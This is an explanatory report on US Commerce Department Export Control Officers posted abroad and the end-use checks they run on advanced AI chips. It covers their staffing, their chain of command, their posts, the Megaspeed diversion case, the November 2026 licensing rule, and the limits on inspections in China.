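# US Export Control Officers Abroad and Their End-Use Checks on AI Chips

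## What are Export Control Officers, who directs them and where are they posted?

Export Control Officers are special agents of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces controls on goods with both civilian and military uses and licenses their export. They work from American embassies and consulates. Their main task is the end-use check, a visit or inquiry to confirm that a foreign company is genuine and that it uses controlled American goods as declared. Those goods include the advanced chips that train and run AI systems, whose export the United States has restricted since 2022. The program had seven positions in 2020. BIS now lists eleven posts, though the head of BIS gave Congress a figure of 25 in July 2026.

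### Licenses, diversion and the two kinds of check

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign party for a stated use. Most American goods don't need one. Under the Export Administration Regulations, whether an item needs a license depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will use it for. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, a 2021 report for Congress by Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, explains that the State Department licenses munitions, the Treasury administers sanctions, and Commerce handles "dual-use" goods, meaning commodities, software or technology with both civilian and military applications. AI chips are among the goods Commerce handles.

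US export controls still apply to goods after they leave the United States. A company in one Asian country might lawfully buy a rack of servers and then sell it to a Chinese firm that could never have obtained a license. This is called diversion, the movement of controlled goods to a user, use or country that the rules do not allow. The shipment can look normal at the American port because the offense happens later, in a country where American customs inspectors do not work. Shipping papers are not enough to detect it, since they contain only what the exporter and the buyer chose to write down.

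Because of this risk, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires licenses even for some countries that are not adversaries. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a BIS rule scheduled for publication and effect on November 19, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS describes as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. For everyone else, a licensing official in Washington has to decide whether a buyer in Malaysia, for example, is what it claims to be.

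The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines two kinds of end-use check on its public page *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*. A pre-license check takes place before Commerce takes final action on a license application and tests the good faith of the company that would receive the goods. A post-shipment verification takes place after the export and confirms that the company lawfully received the goods and is using them lawfully. It can cover goods that needed no license, so a buyer that never applied to BIS may still get a visit. A pre-license check can expose a shell company but can't rule out that a real company will later resell the goods, whereas a post-shipment verification can find that the goods are missing.

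BIS cites 50 U.S.C. 4820(a)(7) and section 734.11 of the Export Administration Regulations as its legal authority. The first is one of the enforcement powers that Congress gave the Commerce Department in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It covers inspections before licensing and verifications after shipment. According to Fergusson and colleagues, the Act has no expiration date, unlike the laws before it.

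### The job

Export Control Officers are BIS special agents who also join the Foreign Commercial Service under limited appointments, which gives them a place on an embassy's staff. The Foreign Commercial Service is the overseas arm of the International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department agency that mainly promotes American exports.

Officers also have two reporting lines. In the International Trade Administration's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer Job* (2026), a vacancy notice from May, the officer reports to the post's Senior Commercial Officer and to the BIS program director. The program director "directs the incumbent" and reviews the officer's performance, so BIS seems to have more say over enforcement. The officer's duties also include some commercial work, such as supporting trade fairs and trade missions where they touch on export controls.

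Officers conduct both kinds of check, investigate suspected violations, brief embassy staff, teach local companies the American rules and help host governments write their own export control laws. Their work covers everything BIS regulates in their region, including matters under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Fastener Quality Act. Candidates need a Top Secret clearance, federal criminal investigator training and a year of specialized experience. That experience can be knowledge of export control law, practice in end-use checks or investigations, or organizing trade seminars, but none of the qualifying options concerns computing hardware.

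As a general rule of international law, a government may not make arrests, search premises or seize goods on another state's territory without that state's consent, so these agents do not act as police abroad. An officer visiting a warehouse in Malaysia has no warrant that binds anyone there and cannot force entry. The job notices are consistent with this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Criminal Investigator Job in Washington, DC* (2026) advertises for an agent at the program's headquarters who must carry a firearm on duty and whose methods include surveillance. The overseas notices call for proficiency in firearms, but the duties they list are checks, liaison, training and investigative support.

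An officer does have leverage, since BIS can refuse a license or put a company it could not verify on a public list. Host governments can also lend their own powers. In June 2025, BIS agents visited Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible export control violations, "in conjunction with Singaporean law enforcement officials", according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) on November 16.

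### Who directs the officers

Howard Lutnick, whom the same joint statement names as Commerce Secretary, heads the chain of command. Below him is Jeffrey Kessler, Under Secretary for Industry and Security, who runs BIS. The Senate confirmed Kessler by 54 votes to 45 on March 13, 2025, according to Mondaq's *Senate Confirms New Leader of BIS*. He still held the post on December 3, 2026, when Brian Mast, a fellow Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused him of helping the chipmaker Nvidia get around export restrictions and of failing to act on suspected smuggling, according to International Business Times' *'The Spy Is Really One Of The Smallest Parts'* (2026). The Commerce Department disputed the accusation and pointed to a sharp rise in penalties.

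David Peters, a former Justice Department trial attorney, is next in the chain of command as Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement. Manufacturing Dive reported that he was confirmed by 51 votes to 47 after a hearing in June 2025. He testified under that title on February 24, 2026, so the evidence that he holds the post is about nine months older than the evidence for Lutnick and Kessler.

The program director comes next, but BIS does not name the director on its current page or in its 2026 job notices. Older BIS pages listed Michael Rufe as program director in February 2013 and Linda Minsker, an assistant director in the Office of Enforcement Analysis, as the program's contact in December 2020.

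It is hard to tell which office the director belongs to because Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* appears under Export Enforcement on one BIS website, while the same page appears under Enforcement Analysis on another. Much of the confusion arises because BIS uses "Export Enforcement" for the whole branch under Peters and "Office of Export Enforcement" for one office within it. Peters (2026), in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, told a House subcommittee that the Office of Export Enforcement and the Office of Enforcement Analysis are both part of his branch. Future of Life Institute's *Export Enforcement (EE)*, a guide to the agencies that matter for AI regulation, describes the usual division of work, in which the Office of Export Enforcement employs special agents to investigate violations and the Office of Enforcement Analysis studies intelligence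 and trade information and conducts end-use checks.

The Office of Enforcement Analysis most likely runs the program, as it did in 2013 and 2020, while the Office of Export Enforcement keeps some authority over the agents in it. The best evidence is BIS's April 2026 advertisement for a headquarters investigator, which places an Export Control Officers division inside Enforcement Analysis. However, the vacancy number contains Export Enforcement's initials, and the new agent must accept reassignment by that office's director.

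Senior staff have changed at both offices. Freifeld and Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters in *Trump administration pushes out official whose unit banned Chinese vehicles, sources say* that Kevin Kurland, who held several high-level posts in 28 years at BIS, left in December 2025. Dan Clutch, a former acting director of the Office of Export Enforcement, had started at the manufacturer Caterpillar that August.

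### The posts

BIS's program page lists eleven officer positions in nine cities, plus an analyst in Canada. The right-hand column below shows the countries whose trade rules each office can explain to exporters.

| Post | Positions | Countries BIS lists for the office |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing (embassy) | 2 | China, South Korea |
| Frankfurt (consulate) | 2 | European Union members, Switzerland |
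| Hong Kong (consulate) | 1 | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| Taipei (American Institute in Taiwan) | 1 | None listed |
| Singapore (embassy) | 1 | Singapore, Malaysia, Australia |
| New Delhi (embassy) | 1 | India, Pakistan |
| Dubai (consulate) | 1 | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Istanbul (consulate) | 1 | Turkey |
| Helsinki (embassy) | 1 | None listed |
| Ottawa | 1 analyst | None listed |

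These country lists are a rough guide to where officers go. BIS has not kept them up to date (Taiwan is still listed under Hong Kong although Taipei has its own position), and officers also travel to countries outside their lists. Even so, the lists show that coverage is thin where BIS is now most worried about chip diversion. Of the five countries in the November 2026 rule, Singapore and Malaysia share one listed position with Australia. BIS puts Brazil among the countries "not covered by an Export Control Office", and it lists Indonesia and Thailand under no office. The two Beijing positions are a special case because China's government limits what those officers can inspect.

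The postings have changed slowly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer Program (ECO Program)*, an archived page from February 2013, lists seven officers responsible for 29 countries, with posts in Abu Dhabi, Beijing, Hong Kong, Moscow, New Delhi and Singapore. In December 2020 the bureau still counted seven officers, but they covered 43 countries. It had added a post in Frankfurt and moved the one in the United Arab Emirates from the embassy in Abu Dhabi to the consulate in Dubai. The Moscow post, which covered Russia and Ukraine, was still listed, but as "vacant".

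Moscow is no longer on the list, and no listed office covers Russia or Ukraine. BIS has added Istanbul, Helsinki and Taipei. If each of the seven offices in 2020 had one position, as the total implies, Beijing and Frankfurt have each gained a second, which brings the number of positions to eleven.

### Positions and people

The figure of eleven officers is almost certainly out of date. In June 2025 Kessler told a House subcommittee that BIS had 12 overseas officers, which may be the eleven plus the Ottawa analyst (Axios, *BIS head defends budget hike request*, 2025). By July 14, 2026 the number had roughly doubled. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee for money to raise the number of "enforcement officials stationed overseas" from 25 to 65. Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*, a commentary on the same budget request, describes the 25 as Export Control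 Officers, so the 12 and the 25 probably refer to the same kind of job.

The figure of 25 may include vacant posts. Kessler gave it in a budget request, next to totals for authorized positions, and did not separate filled posts from empty ones. The 2026 job notices suggest that a good part of the added posts were still unfilled that spring. A March notice, International Trade Administration's *Regional Criminal Investigator (Export Control) Officer* (2026), was for a post in Astana, Kazakhstan. An April notice, International Trade Administration's *Regional Criminal Investigator Export Control Officer* (2026), left the location to the hiring official. Under the May notice, the official would send the recruit to Paris, Panama City, Riyadh, Johannesburg or Seoul, depending on where the need was "most urgently" felt.

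None of those six cities is on BIS's list of eleven positions. Together with those eleven and the Ottawa analyst, they bring the total to 18, which leaves seven of Kessler's 25 without a known location. Some of the seven may be second or third positions at existing posts. BIS was also still hiring staff to manage the expansion. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Senior Export Compliance Specialist Job in Washington, DC* (2026) is a late April advertisement for someone to help run the program's daily operations and budgets.

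An advertisement is weak evidence of a vacancy, since it may reflect a new position, a departure or a routine rotation. Rotation alone guarantees some gaps. The first tour is two years in the May notice and one year in the Astana notice, and both can be extended to a maximum of five years. The April notice is open only to agents with at least three years in front-line law enforcement, which leaves a small pool of candidates for a program that is meant to double in size.

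No vacancy rate for the officers is public. The nearest figure is in a July 29 letter to Lutnick and Kessler from Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Citing the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff. That figure covers the whole department, most of which does not work on export controls. Warren asked how many employees had left BIS since January 20, 2025 and how many of their positions it had refilled, and gave the department until August 12 to answer. The only confirmed vacancy in the program's published lists was in Moscow in 2020, and BIS still counted that post among its seven.

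## How is an end-use check on AI chips done, and what has it caught or missed?

AI chips are hard to check because they are easy to move and customers in other countries can use them remotely. In the best-documented case, Megaspeed, a BIS official noticed a warning sign in September 2024, and BIS blacklisted the company in November 2026.

### The steps of a check

BIS can begin a pre-license check when it receives a license application. For a post-shipment verification, its analysts first search export filings, tips and intelligence for orders that don't fit the buyer. The Commerce Department opened its Megaspeed inquiry in 2024 after what the Departments of Commerce and Justice call "proactive monitoring" of possible chip diversion.

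Trade records can be specific. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reproduces a Malaysian entry from June 2024 for $25.4 million of servers containing Nvidia H800 chips, flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. The buyer was Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, and reporters who went to its registered address found a dilapidated storefront with a construction company's sign outside. Other records are vaguer. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that analyzes trade and corporate records, counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, and concluded that its findings "almost certainly understate" the volume of diversion.

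Export control officers can't force their way in, so they need the company's agreement and often the host government's. A company with a week's notice can borrow equipment or bring it back from elsewhere before the inspection, but officers who arrive unannounced may not get in. Local police can help them enter, but only if the host government also supports the inspection.

On a pre-license visit, the officer has no chips to count yet and instead tries to establish who owns the company, who its customers are and whether the site could run what it has ordered. Electricity supply is a useful test of the last question. An eight-chip server of Nvidia's H100 generation draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 10,000 chips need roughly 12.5 megawatts before cooling. If a buyer has ordered that many chips but leased only two megawatts, the officer has reason to ask why.

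After shipment, the officer can compare the equipment with the export records. The quantity and dollar value in those records are enough to show that much of a shipment is missing. To tell one server from another, the officer needs serial numbers, which usually have to come from the manufacturer or the seller.

A check can have an unfavorable result because chips are missing, or because the company refused the visit, left the address or failed to produce its records. BIS can then deny a pending license, put the company on its Unverified List, open an investigation or propose the company for the Entity List. Exports to foreign parties on the Entity List need a license, which BIS usually refuses. BIS can also send an American supplier an "is informed" letter, a formal notice that sales to a particular customer now need a license.

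In the early 2020s, BIS completed very roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year worldwide, covering everything it regulates. That is about 90 to 140 for each of the eleven listed officers, or one every two working days or so. Their real load is lighter because other embassy staff and agents visiting from the United States do some of the checks. Even so, officers don't have time to spend a week auditing a data center for a routine check. The share of checks that end badly is a poor estimate of how much diversion there is, since BIS picks many of its targets because they already look suspicious.

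### Why AI chips are hard to check

Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through distributors and server makers. Individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside complete servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. An officer walking down an aisle sees metal cases and labels, and a server without its accelerators looks the same from the front. Tom's Hardware also reports that smugglers have removed accelerators from servers after an inspection. Labels are not much more reliable. In a Texas case, investigators broke up a ring that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, according to Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

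A better method is to switch the server on and have its software list the chips' serial numbers. This works for installed machines but not for sealed boxes, which is one reason boxed equipment worries inspectors. Another is that a check establishes only where the chips were that day, and, according to The New York Times, some companies show inspectors their hardware and then ship it elsewhere.

Inspecting the hardware does not show who is using it remotely. A Chinese company can rent computing power in Malaysia and train a model there over the internet, and the officer will still find every server in its rack with the right serial number. To find out who is using the servers, the officer needs customer contracts, ownership records and perhaps access logs, all of which the operator controls.

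### How many servers to ask for

A short calculation (the author's arithmetic, not a BIS procedure) shows how likely a small sample is to reveal missing servers. Suppose a fraction *p* of the servers shipped to a company has disappeared. The officer picks *n* of the shipped servers at random from the export records and asks to see them. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

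| Share of servers gone | Servers drawn | Chance of finding at least one gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 97% |
| 10% | 30 | 96% |
| 1% | 30 | 26% |
| 1% | 300 | 95% |

Detecting large-scale diversion therefore takes much less time than detecting small leaks. If it takes ten minutes to find a server and read its serial number, checking 30 servers takes five hours and checking 300 takes 50.

A check can reliably detect missing machines only if the officer draws the sample from complete export records and the host doesn't learn which machines were chosen in time to fetch them from another site. If the officer instead picks from the machines the host displays, all of them will be present, and the check can't detect any that left. A server missing from the site may be in a warehouse or out for repair, so the company then has to produce it.

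### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singaporean cloud company, formed in 2023 when the Chinese gaming company 7Road split off its overseas business. It rents out Nvidia chips, mostly in Malaysian data centers. Different parties have been inspecting the company since 2024, but there is still no agreed figure for how many chips it bought.

The New York Times counted nearly $2 billion of shipments to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025. Bloomberg used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records and found at least $4.6 billion of hardware and 136,000 chips from the company's launch to November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). Senior Democrats on two committees, citing The Wall Street Journal, put the figure at nearly $12 billion between March 2024 and June 2025 in a letter of December 2, 2026, published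 by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). Customs records from two countries may well miss some purchases, but nobody has publicly explained the gap of more than $7 billion between the last two figures. Inspectors need to know how many chips there should be to work out how many are missing.

BIS made its first known visit in September 2024, when an official went to Megaspeed's data center in Malaysia because of suspicions about how much the company was buying. Three people familiar with the inspection told The New York Times that Nvidia equipment was still in boxes. They said US officials suspected, without conclusive evidence, that some chips had gone on to China. The officials later passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

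In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. BIS agents and Singaporean police made their joint visit in June and interviewed the chief executive, Alice Huang. The departments' joint statement, dated November 16, 2026 (the senators cite it as November 17), does not report what the agents found. The agents probably couldn't have counted many chips, because Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has since said that the chips Megaspeed bought "did not even enter Singapore". Singapore's authorities did not find enough evidence to charge Huang, according to the Associated Press, and are still investigating whether the company made false declarations.

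Nvidia made its own visits and was much more reassuring. In October 2025 it told The New York Times that its employees had just "found no evidence of diversion" and that Megaspeed was running a small commercial cloud. In mid-November it told Bloomberg that its partners' shipments were where they were supposed to be. But according to Cryptopolitan, inventory details received by US officials showed that Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand Blackwell chips. More than half of the 136,000 imported chips were Blackwells, and most of those had arrived over six months earlier.

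Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses. It would not tell Bloomberg whether the stored chips made up the difference, and by mid-December it claimed only to have identified "substantially" all of the products. Stored chips could explain the difference, but that would be odd for a cloud company, which earns nothing from chips in storage.

Later reporting cast doubt on Nvidia's assurances. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg investigation from November 2026. Bloomberg found that Nvidia had told US officials that its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually had. An officer who sampled servers from a list based on that count could have found every one of them and learned nothing about the other 50,000 chips. Two of the eight data center operators that Nvidia said it had visited also told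 Bloomberg that they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang (no relation to Alice Huang), told the Senate Banking Committee that the company's general counsel had halted shipments after Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia's staff inspect some boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). Nvidia's statement to The New York Times four months after the halt did not mention refused boxes. A finding of "no evidence of diversion" can be true even if the host kept part of the stock closed during the visit. Megaspeed still imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025, after the halt, according to Malaysian records reported by Stanciuc.

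Malaysian officials also visited. After suggestions that these visits had cleared the company, Malaysia's trade ministry denied on November 13, 2026 that it had ever cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix. It described the visits as routine monitoring of the data center sector (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia checks AI chip re-exports, denies clearing Megaspeed*). The ministry is now reviewing whether anyone improperly re-exported the chips. Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance American AI chips since July 2025 but requires none to import them, so its permit records won't show how many arrived.

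Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In November 2026 it said it had cooperated with US inspections and hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census could settle a lot if the law firm starts from complete sales records and publishes which chips it can't find, but it would be much less useful if it only counts the chips on hand.

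The Justice Department took the lead in the criminal investigation after the June 2025 check. The New York Times cited unnamed officials as saying the department had asked to lead it, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book". No charges were public as of December 1, 2026.

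BIS then put Megaspeed and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, including Speedmatrix, on the Entity List in a rule dated for publication on November 25. They now need a license for every item under the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS will presume that it should refuse any application. BIS cited a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion but did not state that any diversion had occurred (Bot Mutiny, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List*, 2026).

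The September 2024 inspection looks like a partial success, because a BIS official went to the right building and noticed the boxed chips. The failure came afterwards. Bloomberg reports that Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, well after the visit. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about the company. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. BIS may have lacked proof, or investigators may not have wanted to alert the company. But BIS finally applied a standard of risk, and boxed chips at a fast-growing buyer with Chinese roots were already evidence of risk in 2024.

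### The $2.5 billion server case

Federal prosecutors brought a larger case in 2026 against people connected with the server maker Super Micro Computer. According to Epoch AI, prosecutors accuse employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a pass-through company that was redirecting the servers to China. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege Super Micro's co-founder worked with a Southeast Asian company and a "rotating cast" of brokers.

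Any check against shipping records assumes that the seller is honest. If the allegations are true, that assumption was wrong in this case, because the accused include people on the seller's side, who would be a natural source for the serial numbers and delivery addresses an officer needs. An officer who visited the pass-through company while the servers were still there might also have found nothing wrong.

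### What the November 2026 rule changes

Until November 2026, a company like Megaspeed could buy advanced chips for Malaysia without a license, as long as neither it nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another restricted country. Without a license application, BIS had no reason to do a pre-license check and could visit only after the chips had shipped.

On November 19, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS can now send someone to check on the buyer before a sale and can refuse the sale if the buyer won't cooperate. Under such a requirement, an officer in the Speedmatrix case might have started by visiting that storefront.

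The exemption for American companies depends on who receives or uses the chips, and it covers foreign subsidiaries whose ultimate parent is American, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So a large American cloud company can still equip a data center in Malaysia without a license or a pre-license check. Megaspeed could not have used the exemption, even though most of its chips came from a seller in California. BIS can still visit exempt sites after shipment, and the reports exporters must file should help it choose which ones.

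The rule also applies to chips that stay where they are. Exporters now need a license to send chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will supply "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data center also needs a license if it starts supplying that computing power after it receives the chips. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online retailers, are exempt.

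BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, a score that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Operators must add up the scores of linked data centers that work as one system, so an officer at a single site may see only part of the total.

Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. The requirement gives BIS a reason to ask Southeast Asian operators for their customer lists as well as their serial numbers. BIS has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter export rules, which gives host governments more reason to let its officers in.

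## What can the officers inspect in mainland China and Hong Kong?

In mainland China, the two Beijing officers can inspect only what China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) allows. Since October 2022, BIS has been able to blacklist a Chinese company when the Chinese government holds up a check. That threat got dozens of checks done in 2022 and 2023, but it is much weaker against smuggled chips or buyers BIS has already blacklisted.

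### The 2004 understanding

Chinese authorities spent years frustrating American teams that tried to check on exported computers and other technology, according to USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004). In April 2004 the two governments agreed on an "end-use visit understanding". In October, Kenneth Juster, then the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, said visits had become more routine.

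The text of the U.S.-China understanding on end-use visits is classified, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Export Controls* (2008). The Commerce Department's public fact sheet, *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004), briefly explains that the understanding sets procedures for visits and gives the two sides a way to consult about problems. It doesn't specify how much notice China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) gets, whether Chinese officials attend, or how many visits China will allow.

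In October 2007 MOFCOM announced that Chinese entities may not host foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. So an officer needs MOFCOM's permission even if the company agrees to the visit.

American exporters generally need an End-User Statement when they apply for a license covering more than $50,000 of controlled items, according to the Commerce Department's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The Chinese importer obtains the statement from China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). GAO explains that the statement is meant to make American checks easier.

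In 2008, Commerce and MOFCOM disagreed over the terms for inspecting goods shipped without End-User Statements. BIS had started letting a few trusted Chinese companies receive some goods without these statements or individual licenses, if they accepted on-site reviews. MOFCOM wanted any review to follow either the 2004 terms or a new agreement. Commerce asked the first five companies to get the statements anyway, then agreed with MOFCOM to postpone the first review. Commerce's officer in Beijing told GAO that she knew of no procedures for conducting a review. GAO recommended suspending the program, but Commerce replied that the 2004 understanding covered all export control inspections in China.

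For AI chips, this probably means the officers can most easily check the sales that worry BIS least. Any sizable licensed order will exceed $50,000 and should come with a statement. Smuggled chips have neither a license nor a statement, so to check them the officers would need MOFCOM to let them investigate a Chinese company without the usual paperwork.

### How many checks take place

The public figures are old and incomplete. In October 2000, the Commerce Department announced its 100th end-use check in China since a presidential summit in June 1998, a rate of three or four a month.

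GAO later found that China had restricted the number and scope of post-shipment verifications before 2004. The understanding allowed more verifications, but checks on chipmaking equipment and materials remained limited. From fiscal 2002 through 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses to send such goods to China, and 903 of them, or about 150 a year, required a post-shipment verification.

Commerce stopped GAO from publishing how many of those checks took place, arguing that violators could use the numbers to see where BIS was looking, although similar figures had been public before. BIS does not appear to have published a yearly count of requested, completed and refused checks in China since then.

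BIS's blacklist notices give a minimum count of its checks. Between October 2022 and August 2023, BIS removed 62 Chinese parties from its Unverified List after confirming that they were legitimate. The true number of checks must be higher, since this count excludes companies that failed and companies that were never on the list.

### The 60-day policy

The Unverified List names foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through an end-use check. A listed company can still buy American goods, under restrictions much lighter than those of the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that exporters cannot use license exceptions for shipments to a listed company and must get a written statement from it before sending goods that need no license.

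On October 7, 2022, Matthew Axelrod, then Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, issued a memo that set a timetable for placing companies on the Unverified List and then the Entity List. *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) describes the steps. If a host government's inaction has prevented a check for 60 days after the request, BIS can add the company to the Unverified List. After another 60 days of inaction, BIS "will initiate the interagency regulatory process" to move the company to the Entity List.

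Even after 120 days, a company moves to the Entity List only if a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury approves the move by majority vote.

BIS changed its regulations the same day so that it could list a company because of its government's behavior. Under the new text, a company may pose a risk through circumstances "outside of its own control". This is hard on a company that was willing to let the officers in, but it gives that company a strong reason to press MOFCOM for an inspection date.

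| Date | Chinese parties on the Unverified List |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | 31 added, 9 removed |
| December 2022 | 26 removed after checks |
| August 2023 | 27 removed after checks |

The timing suggests that the threat worked. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period started on October 7, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. It therefore ended on December 6, and the first large group of removals took effect ten days later. BIS wrote that the policy "led directly" to checks in China after "lengthy scheduling delays".

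BIS's treatment of Russia made the threat more credible. On the day the December removals took effect, BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because Russia had kept blocking checks (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List*, 2022). MOFCOM's cooperation does not protect a company from being listed on other grounds. According to the same release, BIS also added Yangtze Memory Technologies, a large Chinese memory-chip maker, for reasons it said were unrelated to a blocked check.

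It is less clear whether BIS still follows the 60-day timetable. The timetable was set in a memo, which a later Assistant Secretary could drop without changing any regulation. The Commerce Department's guide to China, which covers rules up to December 2024, still warns that BIS may list a company if BIS "is prevented from accomplishing" a check, but it gives no deadline. BIS therefore seems to have kept the power to list companies, but it may no longer have to act by a set date.

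China's public complaints have mostly been about the lists. After BIS added Chinese companies to the Unverified List in February 2022, MOFCOM said the move had seriously damaged the international trade order and threatened global supply chains, according to Li (2023). When BIS removed 27 parties from the list in August 2023, MOFCOM credited both countries' joint efforts, and the Foreign Ministry spoke of communication based on "mutual respect", Global Times reported.

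Axelrod answered that delay is itself a security risk. If a host government prevents timely checks, he told Export Compliance Daily (2022), BIS will list companies "to prevent the risk of diversion". China treats a visit as something it may grant to another government, while the United States treats it as a condition of buying the goods. China has no general duty to admit American agents, but the United States can refuse to sell, so BIS's leverage depends on how much the Chinese buyer wants American products.

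### Hong Kong

In 2020 the United States stopped treating Hong Kong separately from mainland China in its export controls, so an AI chip that needs a license for export to Shenzhen now needs one for Hong Kong too. Fergusson and colleagues list the 2020 change among the first Trump administration's measures on China.

BIS keeps a separate officer at the Hong Kong consulate, but the public description of the 2004 understanding mentions MOFCOM and no Hong Kong authority. The published rules do not make clear whose permission the Hong Kong officer needs for access or how often it is refused.

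The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined 676 checks from fiscal 2022 and 2023 that concerned possible diversion to Russia or Belarus, and describes one of them in some detail. The supposed final recipient of a shipment was a Hong Kong company that did not answer BIS's request and had no premises in the city. The officer recommended the company for the Unverified List, but nobody in Washington nominated it, which BIS supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

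Similar lapses occurred in other cases. BIS officers could not complete 94 of the 676 checks, and only eight of those 94 led to an Unverified List entry. BIS staff told the auditors that they should have nominated the parties in another 19 cases but had not. None of these cases involved AI chips, and a listing is not mandatory after every incomplete check. But exporters got no public warning even though the Hong Kong officer had found that the company wasn't there.

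### Chips that China may legally buy

In January 2026, the United States began allowing some exports to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip for training and running AI systems. BIS decides each application separately. The approved H200s should be the easiest AI chips in China to inspect, since BIS knows who each buyer is and how many chips it should have.

The license conditions rely mainly on work by people other than the officers. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026), they include certifications about supply and security, third-party testing, and safeguards to keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. Someone must also certify that no company or institution on the Entity List is involved. The chips pass through the United States for review and a 25% tariff before going to China, according to Semblen's *Lutnick to testify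 publicly on Nvidia chip exports*.

Testing a chip in the United States can confirm its model but not where it will be six months later, and a certification is only as reliable as the company that signs it. A post-shipment verification of a few dozen randomly chosen servers would probably reveal any large-scale diversion, but it wouldn't show who was using the chips remotely.

Few H200 chips had reached China by the summer. Kessler told Congress on July 14 that there had been "minimal exports" of them to China (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). He was referring to both the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026). By mid-August, the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*,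 2026).

The Beijing officers may never be responsible for checking many of the licensed chips. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allows each company up to 100,000 chips, and that most of them must stay outside the mainland. Officers at other posts would have to check those.

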